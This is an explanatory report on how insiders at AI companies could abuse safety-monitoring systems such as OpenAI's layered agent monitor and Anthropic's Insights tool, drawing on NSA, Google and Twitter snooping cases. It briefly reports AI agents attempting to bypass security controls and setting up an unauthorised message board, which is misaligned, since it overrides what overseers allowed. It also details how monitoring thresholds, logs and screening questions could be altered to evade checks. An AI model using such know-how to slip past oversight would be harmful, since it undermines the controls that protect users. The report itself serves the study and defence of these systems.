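# Insider abuse of the monitoring infrastructure built for AI safety

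## What AI companies monitor for safety, and what their staff can see

Safety monitoring is the set of systems an AI company uses to detect misuse by its users and misbehaviour by its own models. Misuse includes asking a chatbot for help with a fraud. An example of misbehaviour is an AI agent (a model that runs code, moves files and uses other software on someone's behalf) doing something its user never asked for. To detect both, the company records what people and models write, scores the records automatically, and lets some staff read the ones that look suspicious.

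Those staff are insiders, meaning employees, contractors and executives with authorised access to an organisation's systems. Some have privileged access, which goes beyond an ordinary employee's and can include the power to read any record or change a system's settings. They can misuse these systems without having to break in. Hospitals and banks have the same problem, but safety monitoring exists specifically to let a few people see what nobody else can.

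AI companies monitor models at several stages of development and use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the work into containing models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, watching them closely when the company's own staff use them, and protecting against misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing something other than what its developers or users intended) once outside customers have them. Monitoring of a customer's chat is quite different from monitoring of an employee's agent session.

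### A consumer conversation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a former partner's email account. The route below for that request is generic, and companies differ in how long they keep data and how many people review it.

The company's servers pass the user's message to the model and send back the answer. They also save both in a conversation log, with account details and times. The app needs this log anyway to show users their past chats. The log therefore exists before anything suspicious happens, and it covers every user, including the many who have told a chatbot about their health, marriage or employer.

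Besides logs of the full text, AI companies keep usage telemetry, which is data about how people use a service (counts, times, topics, summaries). Product teams and researchers work mostly with telemetry, through tools such as Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), and many of them may never need to open a log.

Then an automated classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scores the exchange for things like hacking or fraud. It has to do this for every message from every user, which shapes much of the design. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* explains that a language model with extra training can catch misuse effectively, but that running a monitor about as capable as the chatbot can double the cost of each answer. A cheaper alternative is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads activations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally while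 it processes text, and scores them for one property, such as harmful intent. The model has already computed these numbers to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no cost. Companies use both approaches. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* notes that OpenAI runs classifiers on activations and that Anthropic has built separate safety classifiers for its most advanced models.

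If the score passes a threshold, the system raises a flag. The score and flag are new data that record a judgement about a person, who usually never sees it. Someone at the company chose the threshold, which determines how many private conversations human reviewers see. A low threshold sends them many harmless conversations, such as those of people who forgot their own passwords.

The flagged conversation joins a queue for review by an employee or a contractor. The reviewer has to read the flagged line and usually more of the conversation, since a question about getting into an email account could come from a locked-out owner or a stalker. In a hard case the reviewer may also want the account's earlier conversations. This greatly widens access, from one flagged exchange to a person's whole history, most of which the monitoring system never flagged.

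The reviewer then does nothing, sends a warning, or suspends or closes the account. The company might report a threat to someone's life to the police. It keeps the decision on file in case the user appeals. A careful company also keeps an audit trail, a record of who viewed or changed what, when, and the reason they gave. The people who can now read the conversation include the reviewer, whoever handles escalations, the engineers who administer the storage, and probably the team that builds the classifiers, which needs real examples to train and test them.

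An alert can also be useful with much less information than this. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes the safety alerts that businesses can sign up for if they build their own agents on OpenAI's models. The notification contains only an identifying number. To learn more, the customer must fetch the alert using a key with a specific permission for that project, and the alert gives a category of concern but no transcript. Even the category may be blank for customers on Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not store their content. OpenAI tells these customers that a flag means only that the agent's actions need review, and that the alerts are not a complete audit history. These limits apply to customers and don't show what OpenAI's own staff can see, though the same design would in principle work for staff too.

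### An agent session inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published more than most AI companies about how it monitors its own agents, and its monitoring system has grown quickly. In March 2026, one of the company's models was reading everything that nearly all its internal coding agents saw and did, including the reasoning they wrote. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026), a secondary account, the system flagged attempts to bypass security controls, and serious cases went to people.

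OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that the monitor has to follow the entire trajectory of a model that may work for hours, days or weeks, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence adds up to something nobody would approve. This reason is sound, but it creates a privacy problem, because a session that long picks up whatever the employee's files and messages contain.

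OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own risk framework. OpenAI said it had previously focused monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the expanded monitoring covered all training and testing with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra. It required computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored work consumed.

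OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the resulting system as four numbered layers with people at the end. The account below relies on OpenAI's descriptions for what each layer takes in, but the details about storage and access are mostly inferred from what such a layer needs to work. As an example, suppose an OpenAI engineer gives an Astra agent a long programming task.

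Layer 0 consists of activation probes. They run at every sampled token (the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step), so a long session yields a huge number of scores. OpenAI could keep only the scores or keep the activations too. People can't read raw activations, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built a tool at Anthropic that turns them into ordinary sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Those sentences can reveal traits of the user that the model has inferred from context, such as gender or occupation. If OpenAI keeps the activations, it is therefore storing personal data. The people with a reason to handle that data are the researchers who build the probes and set their thresholds.

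When the probes flag a session, it passes to layer 1, a model-based reviewer, and from this stage on the material is readable. OpenAI describes the later stages as increasingly sophisticated automated investigators that examine the agent's tool actions and any available reasoning. Such a reviewer presumably writes a verdict that quotes or paraphrases the session, which would create a second record of the engineer's work in addition to the original log.

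Layer 2 is an investigative agent. If the name is accurate, it can gather further evidence as well as judge what it receives, so it needs privileged access to other records. Unless the company has guarded against this, anyone who can give the agent instructions can use it to read records they don't have permission to read themselves. Layer 3 is an automated investigation. Based on the August description, it would be the most thorough and most expensive stage, and it would probably produce a case file of everything the system found.

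The system can also page staff. As of August, a flagged process stops if the safety and research teams cannot confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In the version OpenAI described in July, the monitor could also pause a session and alert the engineer using it, who could review the session and let the work continue. The 30-minute limit is good for safety but makes access control harder, because responders cannot rule out a false alarm in that time if they have to wait for a manager to let them see the session. A company with such a limit either gives its responders standing access to everything or relies on break-glass access, which is emergency access that the system grants at once and someone reviews afterwards.

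OpenAI evaluates its monitoring in part by testing it on recorded incidents and auditing current internal traffic. The company reported in July that it had replayed a small set of earlier internal sessions, rebuilding the environments as best it could, to see how new safeguards would perform. Some sessions therefore stay on file as test material after an incident is over, and the people who evaluate the monitors handle them, as did the people who responded at the time.

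OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme, begun in November, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce independently evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The protocols include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors are not OpenAI staff, but their authorised access to its systems puts them in an insider's position, and the protocols largely treat them as insiders.

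It is much less clear who writes the access rules than what the layers are. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a generic frontier AI company from public documents and looked for the person or body responsible for each control. They found fairly detailed information on enforcement, including access controls and the monitoring pipeline, but little on policy. They found no public document identifying who decides what the access rules should be or who has the authority to pause or restrict a system. They acknowledge that companies may well have people in these roles without disclosing it publicly. Their concern is loss of control of AI systems rather than employee snooping, but their point applies to both. An access control is only as strict as the policy it enforces, and if nobody watches the policy as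 a whole, many small exceptions can weaken it without any one of them looking wrong.

### What an insider could misuse

Conversation logs, usage telemetry and activation probes all appear in these two routes, but red-team tooling comes from a different part of the work. Red-teamers attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses before others do. Their tooling consists of attack prompts, automated attackers, models without safeguards, and unpublished findings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of three approaches to measuring alignment, and a company that does this work for long will accumulate material that is dangerous if misused.

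| Asset | What it holds | Who plausibly needs it | How an insider could misuse it (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Full text, account details, times | Reviewers, incident responders, classifier builders | Reading an acquaintance's chats, or copying a public figure's |
| Usage telemetry | Counts, times, topics, summaries | Analysts, product teams, safety researchers | Narrowing a group until it contains one identifiable person |
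| Activation probes | Scores, and activations if the company stores them | Monitoring and interpretability researchers | Scoring users for a trait with no safety purpose, such as political views |
| Red-team tooling | Working attacks, models without safeguards, unpublished findings | Red-teamers and the engineers who fix what they find | Selling it, taking it to a rival, or using it on the live product |

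The simplest misuse is looking someone up. An insider searches for a person by name or email address, and the motive may be nothing more than curiosity or jealousy. No data leaves the company, so the only trace is an entry in the audit log, and the search will be noticed only if the company keeps such a log and someone reads it.

Taking data or tools is closer to ordinary theft, and a company has more chances to notice it because the insider has to move something. Theft of red-team tools can still be harder to detect than theft of a thousand conversation transcripts, because a working attack may be a paragraph that its author can remember.

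An insider, or the company's leadership, could also turn monitoring on colleagues or critics. The internal agent monitoring described above already covers what employees do with the company's models. An executive who wants to know which engineer talked to a journalist would therefore have most of the tools needed, and could call the search a security investigation, which might be partly true. Unlike in private snooping, the person misusing the system may also be the one who sets its rules.

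Altering the monitoring does the least visible damage. An insider who controls the settings could exempt an account from scoring, raise a threshold, or delete log entries. This alone might protect a friend or let a dangerous model session continue unseen. Combined with any of the other misuses, it removes the evidence. The standard remedy is separation of duties, which divides a task so that no one person can both commit an abuse and hide it. A common form is two-person approval, which requires a second authorised person to agree to a sensitive action.

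### Why anyone needs this access

Companies cannot keep people out of monitoring entirely by automating it. Automated systems flag some harmless content and miss some harmful content, as OpenAI tells its own customers, so somebody has to be able to check their decisions. A novelist who loses an account because a classifier misread a question about poisons can fairly ask for a person to review the case. An engineer who wants to fix the classifier needs to see what it got wrong.

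Large incidents make the need for access to original transcripts clearer. After the Hugging Face incident, the evaluation group METR investigated independently. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's small team had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and some 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. No group of people could read that much, so METR used AI and spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis. The investigators still wondered whether their AI had described the other AI truthfully. Only someone who can open the originals can settle that doubt, and an investigator can't know in advance which of the 1,300 transcripts will matter.

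Automation reduces the number of conversations that staff read. Carlucci and colleagues describe a generic company where software flags, filters and summarises, and people examine only a minority of cases in depth. Automation does much less to reduce the number of conversations staff could read, because the few remaining reviewers still need to be able to open whatever the software sends them, which in practice can mean permission to open anything. Security engineers apply the rule of least privilege, which gives each person only the access their present task needs. This fits a reviewer with a queue quite well, but it fits an incident investigator badly because investigators start without knowing what their task will involve.

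Telemetry involves a milder version of the same trade-off. A tool can withhold summaries of any group with fewer than a minimum number of people or conversations, known as the aggregation threshold. A high threshold protects individuals but also hides small clusters of misuse, which may be the ones a safety team is looking for.

### What is documented at AI companies

AI companies' safety monitoring systems are well documented, especially OpenAI's, but there appears to be no public, documented case of an AI company's staff misusing them. OpenAI had insider cases in 2026, but none is a documented abuse of these systems. The misuses described above are therefore possibilities inferred from the systems' design. Most of the evidence on how people behave with similar access comes from intelligence agencies, hospitals and technology firms outside AI.

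The more likely abuse is to become public, the more reassuring the lack of reports is. For example, using invented numbers, someone might initially think there is a 50 percent chance that abuse has occurred at a given company. If they believe such abuse would have become public 10 percent of the time, hearing of no case should lower their estimate to about 47 percent. If they believe it would have become public 80 percent of the time, their estimate should fall to about 17 percent.

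There are good reasons to think the true figure is nearer the low end. Some employees read conversations as part of their job, so improper access can leave the same records as proper access, apart from the reason the employee typed in. Users have no way of noticing that someone has read their chats. A company that catches an employee can dismiss them quietly, and will often prefer to, since the story would frighten customers. Many of the monitoring systems are also very new. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, which leaves little time for anyone to misuse it, get caught, and have the case reach a court or a newspaper.

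None of this is evidence that abuse has happened. AI companies may have hired more careful people, or logged access more strictly from the start, than the hospitals and agencies whose failures are on record. Outsiders can't currently tell, because the companies own the audit trails that would show it.

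## Looking people up in conversation logs

A reviewer who works only from a queue reads the conversations the software selects, and on a service with hundreds of millions of users, these will hardly ever come from someone the reviewer knows. Looking up a particular person requires other features, which companies have good reasons to build.

Reviewers want to see the account's history in hard cases. Staff need to search by name or email address when a user appeals a ban or the police send a request about a named account. Investigators may also want to search the text itself, for example to find all the accounts in a fraud campaign that reuse one phrase.

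With these features, a reviewer can read a former partner's chats by typing in an email address they already know. This requires no permission beyond what the reviewer already has for their job. The same search works for a celebrity whose secrets a tabloid would buy, or a business rival who has drafted plans with the chatbot. Dissidents are even more exposed because text search doesn't require a name. An insider working for a government could search for a banned slogan and get a list of accounts the government didn't know about. Text search also finds people who have never used the chatbot, since users write about their bosses, patients and ex-wives by name.

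This is an inference from what the work requires. In their public policies, AI companies explain who may read conversations and why, but hardly mention search.

### What the companies' policies allow

The table below covers ordinary consumer accounts. It draws on OpenAI's help page *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services*; a similar page from Anthropic and its *How long do you store my data?*; Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*; Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023); and a consumer FAQ (2025) from xAI, which now goes by SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI, *Enterprise FAQs*). For Meta's retention period, the table relies on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms and found that Meta's policy does not specify one for AI chats.

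| Company | Who may read chats | Stated reasons | How long records last |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A limited number of authorised staff and outside service providers | Abuse and security investigations, support and troubleshooting, legal matters, improving models unless the user opts out | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat, longer for security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic | Designated Trust & Safety staff | Enforcing the usage policy, or feedback that the user agreed to share | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 2 years for flagged chats and 7 years for their classifier scores; 5 years for feedback |
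| Google | Trained reviewers, including those of outside firms | Improving services, safety, enforcing terms | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for reviewed chats |
| Meta | "People", with no further detail | Improving its AI features, among other things | No stated period |
| xAI | A limited number of authorised staff | Improving models, investigating security incidents and misuse, legal obligations | Up to 30 days after deletion, longer for safety, security or legal reasons |

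Several of these reasons are unrelated to catching misuse. OpenAI's reasons include fixing problems with the product, so engineers and support agents can qualify for access as well as safety reviewers. OpenAI also says that it monitors and logs all access to user content and that staff must have security and privacy training before they get access.

Anthropic's rule looks the strictest, since its employees cannot open conversations by default. But according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, if users let the company train on their chats, a small number of staff involved in model training may also have access, after software has removed the link to the user's ID. The first help page lists two exceptions but does not mention these staff.

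Removing the link between a chat and its account helps protect against looking people up. Google does this before it sends chats to outside firms, so a contractor at one of those firms should not be able to type in an ex-girlfriend's email address and read what she wrote. It works less well if the chat itself contains her name, employer and street, as a request for help with a CV would. It is also hard to apply to the staff who enforce the rules, because they need to know which account to suspend.

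Companies keep chats longest when they have flagged or reviewed them. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for up to two years and its score for up to seven, even if the flag was a mistake, unless someone corrects it. Private modes don't fully prevent access to chats. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, during which human reviewers may still help with safety work.

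These are statements of what staff may do, and a rule against unnecessary access is much weaker than software that blocks it. Stanford researchers reviewed 28 privacy documents from six American AI developers, including all of those above except xAI. They found that some developers keep chats indefinitely and that the policies omit essential information about the companies' practices, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025).

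Business customers have obtained more protection. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping text from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose agreements had previously let them store nothing with it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* promised them that only a small set of approved reviewers could open this text and that a log the reviewers cannot alter would record every access. The consumer help pages above contain no such promise about the log. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in September that many customers had objected anyway. Anthropic now plans to let them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage and choose who reviews flagged activity. Its *Covered Models* describes a phased rollout from autumn 2026. OpenAI has announced a system with a similar aim. Anthropic's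 change should greatly reduce what its own insiders can read, but it gives the customer's insiders more to read, and they may be more curious because the conversations are their colleagues'.

### What Meta's contractors saw

In August 2025, four contract workers told Business Insider about conversations with Meta's chatbot that they had reviewed. They worked through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that recruit people to help train AI. According to Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, the workers said users had shared real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had sent selfies or explicit photos. The workers also said that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar projects for other Silicon Valley clients. Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including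 Selfies* adds that they repeatedly saw such details and that two of them had seen selfies.

Meta replied that it has strict policies on access to personal data and limits what contractors see. It also confirmed that contractors on projects to personalise its AI may see some personal information. So the access was mostly authorised. None of the four contractors is reported to have looked up someone they knew, and they were checking the quality of answers rather than looking for misuse. The AI incident database of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, nevertheless classed the exposure as a harm that had already happened (OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025) gives the reasoning).

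The four people's accounts show that identifiable chats reached people who worked for a platform hired by Meta, but four accounts are too few to show how common this was across Meta's projects. Similar reports had appeared in 2019 about contractors who listened to recordings from Apple's Siri. Smith notes that Apple had no specific procedures for sensitive recordings at the time.

Meta describes stronger precautions for voice recordings on its Quest headsets. It uses monitored systems meant to show reviewers only what the task requires, and it changes the pitch of the voice. Text is harder to disguise because the identifying details are often what the user wanted help with.

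### Why reviewers mostly read innocent people's chats

If harmful conversations are rare, most of the conversations that even a good classifier flags will come from people who are doing nothing wrong.

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier flags 90 percent of the harmful ones and 0.1 percent of the rest. Each day it would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so over 99 percent of the flagged conversations would be innocent.

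Even if the classifier raised only a tenth as many false alarms, reviewers would get about 1,000 innocent conversations along with the 90 harmful ones, so 92 percent of the queue would still be innocent. That share depends more on how common harm is. If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, the original classifier would flag 9,000 of them and about the same 10,000 innocent ones, so only a little over half of the queue would be innocent. Real services probably see both rare and common kinds of harm, since petty fraud must be far more common than attempts to build a weapon.

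Companies can also add a second automated check before human review. If it correctly cleared 95 percent of the innocent conversations and kept all the harmful ones, reviewers would see about 590 conversations a day, of which 500 would be innocent. This would greatly improve privacy, although most of what they read would still come from people who had done nothing wrong.

Without the second check, the work would also need many reviewers, each of whom would be another insider. At three minutes per conversation, 10,090 conversations take about 500 hours, or 63 eight-hour shifts every day.

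The innocent conversations in the queue are unlikely to be a random sample, either. A classifier tends to wrongly flag text that resembles harm, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a message from someone who wants to know if her husband is tracking her phone. These conversations are probably at least as sensitive as the average chat.

This makes a dishonest reviewer harder to detect, because nearly every legitimate entry in the access records also concerns an innocent stranger. Flagged chats also accumulate. If the company in the example kept them for two years, the longest period Anthropic allows, it would hold about 7.3 million innocent ones.

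### How people have used similar access elsewhere

The NSA, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, has given an unusually detailed account of staff looking people up (NSA, 2013). In a September 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, its inspector general listed 12 substantiated cases of intentional misuse since January 2003. The office had two more investigations open and was considering another.

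Most of the motives were personal. In seven cases the employee targeted a spouse or a current or former partner. One woman suspected an affair after finding a foreign number in her husband's phone. She ordered the system to collect calls on that number, and it recorded her husband's voice. Over about five years, a man collected and listened to calls from nine women's phone numbers. A soldier queried phone numbers in a foreign country because he was learning its language.

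Some of the employees had a work-related excuse, and may have believed it. One woman said she routinely entered the phone numbers of foreigners she met socially, to make sure they weren't "shady characters". A man said he was practising when he searched for six of his ex-girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access.

In the case closest to a chatbot reviewer's position, an employee was reading a legitimate intelligence target's communications as part of the job and learned that the target had a relative in the United States. The employee then broke the rules by running a search for information about the relative. A reviewer who reads a flagged chat about a violent ex-husband could look up the ex-husband in much the same way.

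Audits of the search records found four of the 12 cases. Five emerged from employees' own admissions or polygraph tests, one from an internal compliance office, and one because a woman suspected that the man she was sleeping with was listening to her calls and told another government employee. The letter doesn't include how the agency discovered the remaining case.

The audits that found misuse found it quickly. A review caught the man with the six email addresses four days after he searched for them, and the other three audit cases surfaced in the same year as the searches. By contrast, an employee who looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004 reported it only in 2011, when he had a polygraph coming up. The man with the nine phone numbers began his searches in about 1998 and came under investigation in 2003. The letter does not attribute any of the seven cases involving civilians posted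 abroad to an audit. Audits there may have been weaker, but seven cases are too few to be sure.

The letter includes only the cases that someone found, so its low count of twelve in more than ten years at a large spy agency may understate the abuse. At least three of the cases came out because of a polygraph, which US law stops most private employers from using on their staff. An AI company with the same number of employees snooping and the same audits would therefore probably catch fewer of them.

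The agency's software did block one improper search, when the man who looked up his girlfriend also tried his own home number. It blocked that search because the number belonged to an American, but it still showed him his girlfriend's call records because she was a foreigner. Seven of the 12 employees retired or resigned before the agency could discipline them.

Other cases include hospital staff opening patients' records, improper FBI database searches, and ByteDance's tracking of journalists. Two cases from technology firms are especially relevant because the insiders had access to ordinary users' accounts.

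In July 2010 Google fired David Barksdale, a site reliability engineer who helped keep its services running. His job gave him access to databases of emails, chat logs and other user data, according to CRN's *Google Engineer Fired In Teen Cyber-Stalking, Privacy Flap*. He allegedly used that access to spy on four teenagers he had met through a technology group in Seattle. The Los Angeles Times' *Google fires employee for snooping on users* reports that Google confirmed firing him for breaking its privacy rules but did not confirm the details, which came from the gossip site Gawker. ITPro's *Google fires engineer for breaking privacy policy* mentions a suggestion that he did it to show off.

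Google acted after parents and children complained, according to The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails*. CRN reports that the snooping had by then gone on for months. The families knew about it because Barksdale had boasted about his access and harassed the teenagers with what he found. If he had read their messages and kept quiet, they would have had nothing to complain about. Google confirmed that it had previously dismissed another employee for a similar breach, and it promised to monitor its staff more closely.

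In the Twitter case, Ahmad Abouammo joined the company in 2013 as a media partnerships manager, according to Ballotpedia's *Abouammo v. United States*. He gave a Saudi official confidential information about Saudi dissidents who posted on Twitter, and the official wired him $300,000, according to *SCOTUS* (2026), a legal summary of the case. A second employee, Ali Alzabarah, also looked up accounts for Saudi Arabia. A media partnerships manager had no obvious need for confidential information about dissidents, which suggests that Twitter let employees see much more than their jobs required.

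FBI agents were already investigating leaks of Twitter account information when they visited Abouammo at his home in Seattle. He told them that the payments were for consulting, then went upstairs and created a false invoice to support this, but the file's date and time exposed the forgery. The summary does not specify what first alerted the FBI to the leaks, so the case is better evidence about motive than about detection.

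A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and he received a sentence of more than three years. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024 but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025). On 11 June 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for falsifying the invoice. Raymond's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (2026) reported that the justices found prosecutors had tried him for it in the wrong state. He had made the invoice in Seattle, but the trial took place in California. The ruling did not address whether he had passed on user data. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit in its formal judgment, *Abouammo v. United States* (2026).

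Barksdale was an infrastructure engineer and Abouammo was a partnership manager; neither was a safety reviewer. If an AI company carefully vets only its review team but gives infrastructure engineers or partnership managers the same data, its vetting doesn't cover the kinds of employee involved in these two cases.

### What a chat log would add

A chat log is in some ways more revealing than any of these records. The man who looked up his girlfriend's number saw metadata, which is information about calls but not what anyone said in them. Chatbot users often explain why they are doing something, and they don't expect the chatbot to judge them. People also use chatbots to draft messages, so the log can contain the angry email they decided not to send. Barksdale could have read only the version they sent, unless the angry one was still in a drafts folder.

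Newer assistants also hold data from outside the conversation. Google lists call and message logs, contacts, files and screen content among the data that its Gemini apps may collect, depending on the user's device and permissions. It also lists chat summaries and personalised insights that the apps generate. An insider who could open all of this together might learn about someone's divorce without reading months of conversations.

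In other respects the log contains less. It includes the other side of a relationship only if the user pastes it in, and an insider can't redirect it at a new target, as NSA employees did when they ordered the collection of future calls. It is also easy to misread. A question about hiding money from a spouse might come from a novelist, a worried friend or the spouse. A jealous ex is unlikely to consider these possibilities calmly, so the log could do harm even where it is misleading.

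Saudi dissidents on Twitter posted in public, so the official could tell whose details were worth buying. Chatbot accounts usually show nothing to the public. A government looking for its critics among chatbot users would need their email addresses or an insider who could search the text of conversations, so text search is the most dangerous feature for this kind of spying.

Victims would probably also find the abuse harder to notice. The woman in the NSA case and the teenagers in Seattle had some reason to suspect a particular person with access. Someone whose ex knows something they told only to a chatbot also has a strong clue, but would most likely suspect a stolen password or an unlocked phone before suspecting an employee of the AI company.

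## Searching usage data for patterns and groups

Text search finds only people who used the words the searcher thought of, so a search for a banned slogan misses a dissident who never types it. A language model can instead read every conversation in a sample and answer a question about each one, such as whether the user is unhappy with their government. AI companies have built tools that work roughly like this, mostly to learn what people use chatbots for.

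The best documented system is Anthropic Insights, called Clio until August 2026. The announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), compares it to Google Trends, which shows what the public searches for without showing who is searching. The accompanying research paper, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), describes the design in unusual detail, including the wording of most of the instructions the system gives its models.

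### How a run works

Suppose a nurse asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help her write a complaint about understaffing, and she names the hospital and her manager.

An analyst usually starts with a random sample of conversations. The analyst can narrow the sample by searching for a text pattern or by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation.

Next the analyst writes the questions that a model will answer about every conversation. A typical question is what the user's overall request was. The model has instructions to leave out names, places and other proper nouns, so its answer for the nurse might be that the user wanted help with a complaint about staffing at work. Other questions have a category or a number as the answer, such as a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is, and the software counts those answers.

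To group written answers, the software turns each one into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, which places answers with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each answer to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The nurse's complaint would probably end up near other complaints about work, even if those users worded theirs differently.

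The system discards any cluster that falls below the aggregation threshold. The threshold applies to accounts as well as conversations, because otherwise one user with many conversations could meet it alone.

A more capable model then reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster, along with similar answers from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description without private details. Finally, a model rates each description for privacy, from 1 (it identifies a person) to 5 (it identifies nobody), and the system removes those that fail. A description passes with a 3, which means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. The analyst sees something like "Draft complaints about working conditions" and the size of the cluster, but not the nurse's message.

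Tamkin and colleagues tested these protections on 5,000 conversations. About 10 percent of the raw conversations contained private information, which they defined to include details that identify a small group or organisation. The figure fell to about 1.5 percent after the first model summarised the conversations, and none was found in the final cluster descriptions. Another model checked the text for private information, though it was right on 98 percent of a separate test set.

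These results are reassuring about analysts who see only the clusters. The 1.5 percent matters more when considering the few staff who can enter the restricted environment where the processing happens. In a run of 250,000 conversations, that rate would leave about 3,750 summaries that could still identify a person or small group.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run over 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. At that rate, a run over a million would have cost about $490 in 2024, which is unlikely to deter an insider who already has access.

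### Research runs and safety runs

Everything above describes the research mode. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company also uses a different version of the tool to improve its safety systems. The table compares the two modes as Anthropic and the 2024 paper describe them.

| | Research runs | Safety runs |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group shown | A minimum number of accounts and conversations | No minimum |
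| Final privacy check | Removes clusters that contain private details | None |
| Link to accounts | None in the results | Staff can trace results to individual accounts |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, and sometimes the public | A small number of authorised staff |
| Conversations covered | Consumer accounts | Consumer accounts and some traffic from developers who build on Claude |

The safety mode is useful because a spammer with a handful of accounts might fall below the threshold, and because the company needs to identify individual accounts to suspend them. In one case, the tool found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so human review of individual flagged chats would probably have missed the pattern. Anthropic investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them.

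Authorised staff, such as the Trust & Safety team, can use a feature called "traces" to open representative conversations from a cluster. They can go from a map of what thousands of people are discussing to the text of one person's chat without first knowing that person's name.

### The power to choose the question

Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic had a model check whether each conversation in a sample related to US politics or voting, "even if only loosely". Trust & Safety staff reviewed the resulting clusters and ran further analyses on some. They also read a limited number of conversations and removed some accounts, mostly for campaigning tasks that broke Anthropic's rules.

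Anthropic disclosed this work, and it had a clear safety purpose. But the screening question is text that an analyst can change. If an insider changed it to ask whether the user criticises a particular government, the run could in principle list the accounts of that government's critics. The same method could find people who are considering a lawsuit against a certain company, or who have confided that they are gay. These examples are inferences from the design, not reported cases.

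Such a list would also contain mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that when a question demands a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even if there is little evidence. In its hypothetical example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might decide that someone dislikes it because they asked for book recommendations. An error like that distorts a percentage in a research run, but it could put an innocent person in danger if the output is a list of suspected dissidents.

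Anthropic puts research questions through review. In early 2026 it let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams checked the final questions against the standards for its own research. For safety runs, Anthropic has publicly described who can see the results in much more detail than who has to approve a question.

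Somebody also has to decide whether a run counts as safety work. That decision is at least as sensitive as the choice of question, because labeling a run as safety work removes the threshold and the final privacy check and makes results traceable to accounts. The right label isn't always obvious. A study of how people discuss an election could be social research or a search for propaganda, depending on who is asking and why.

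When a research run turns up violations of Anthropic's rules, Anthropic's standard practice is to pass the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. This is reasonable, since few people would want the company to ignore a cluster of fraud it had found by accident. But it means that a question asked for research can lead staff to examine individual accounts.

A company can also loosen the limits on its own tool. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed the lack of any analysis by geography among the tool's protections against misuse. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported figures for the United States from an Insights analysis of 250,000 conversations. About 5.75 percent of US conversations involved politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. Either the tool could now separate conversations by country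 or someone had separated them by other means. The published percentages don't identify anyone, but an insider working for a foreign government would find it very useful to be able to select conversations by country.

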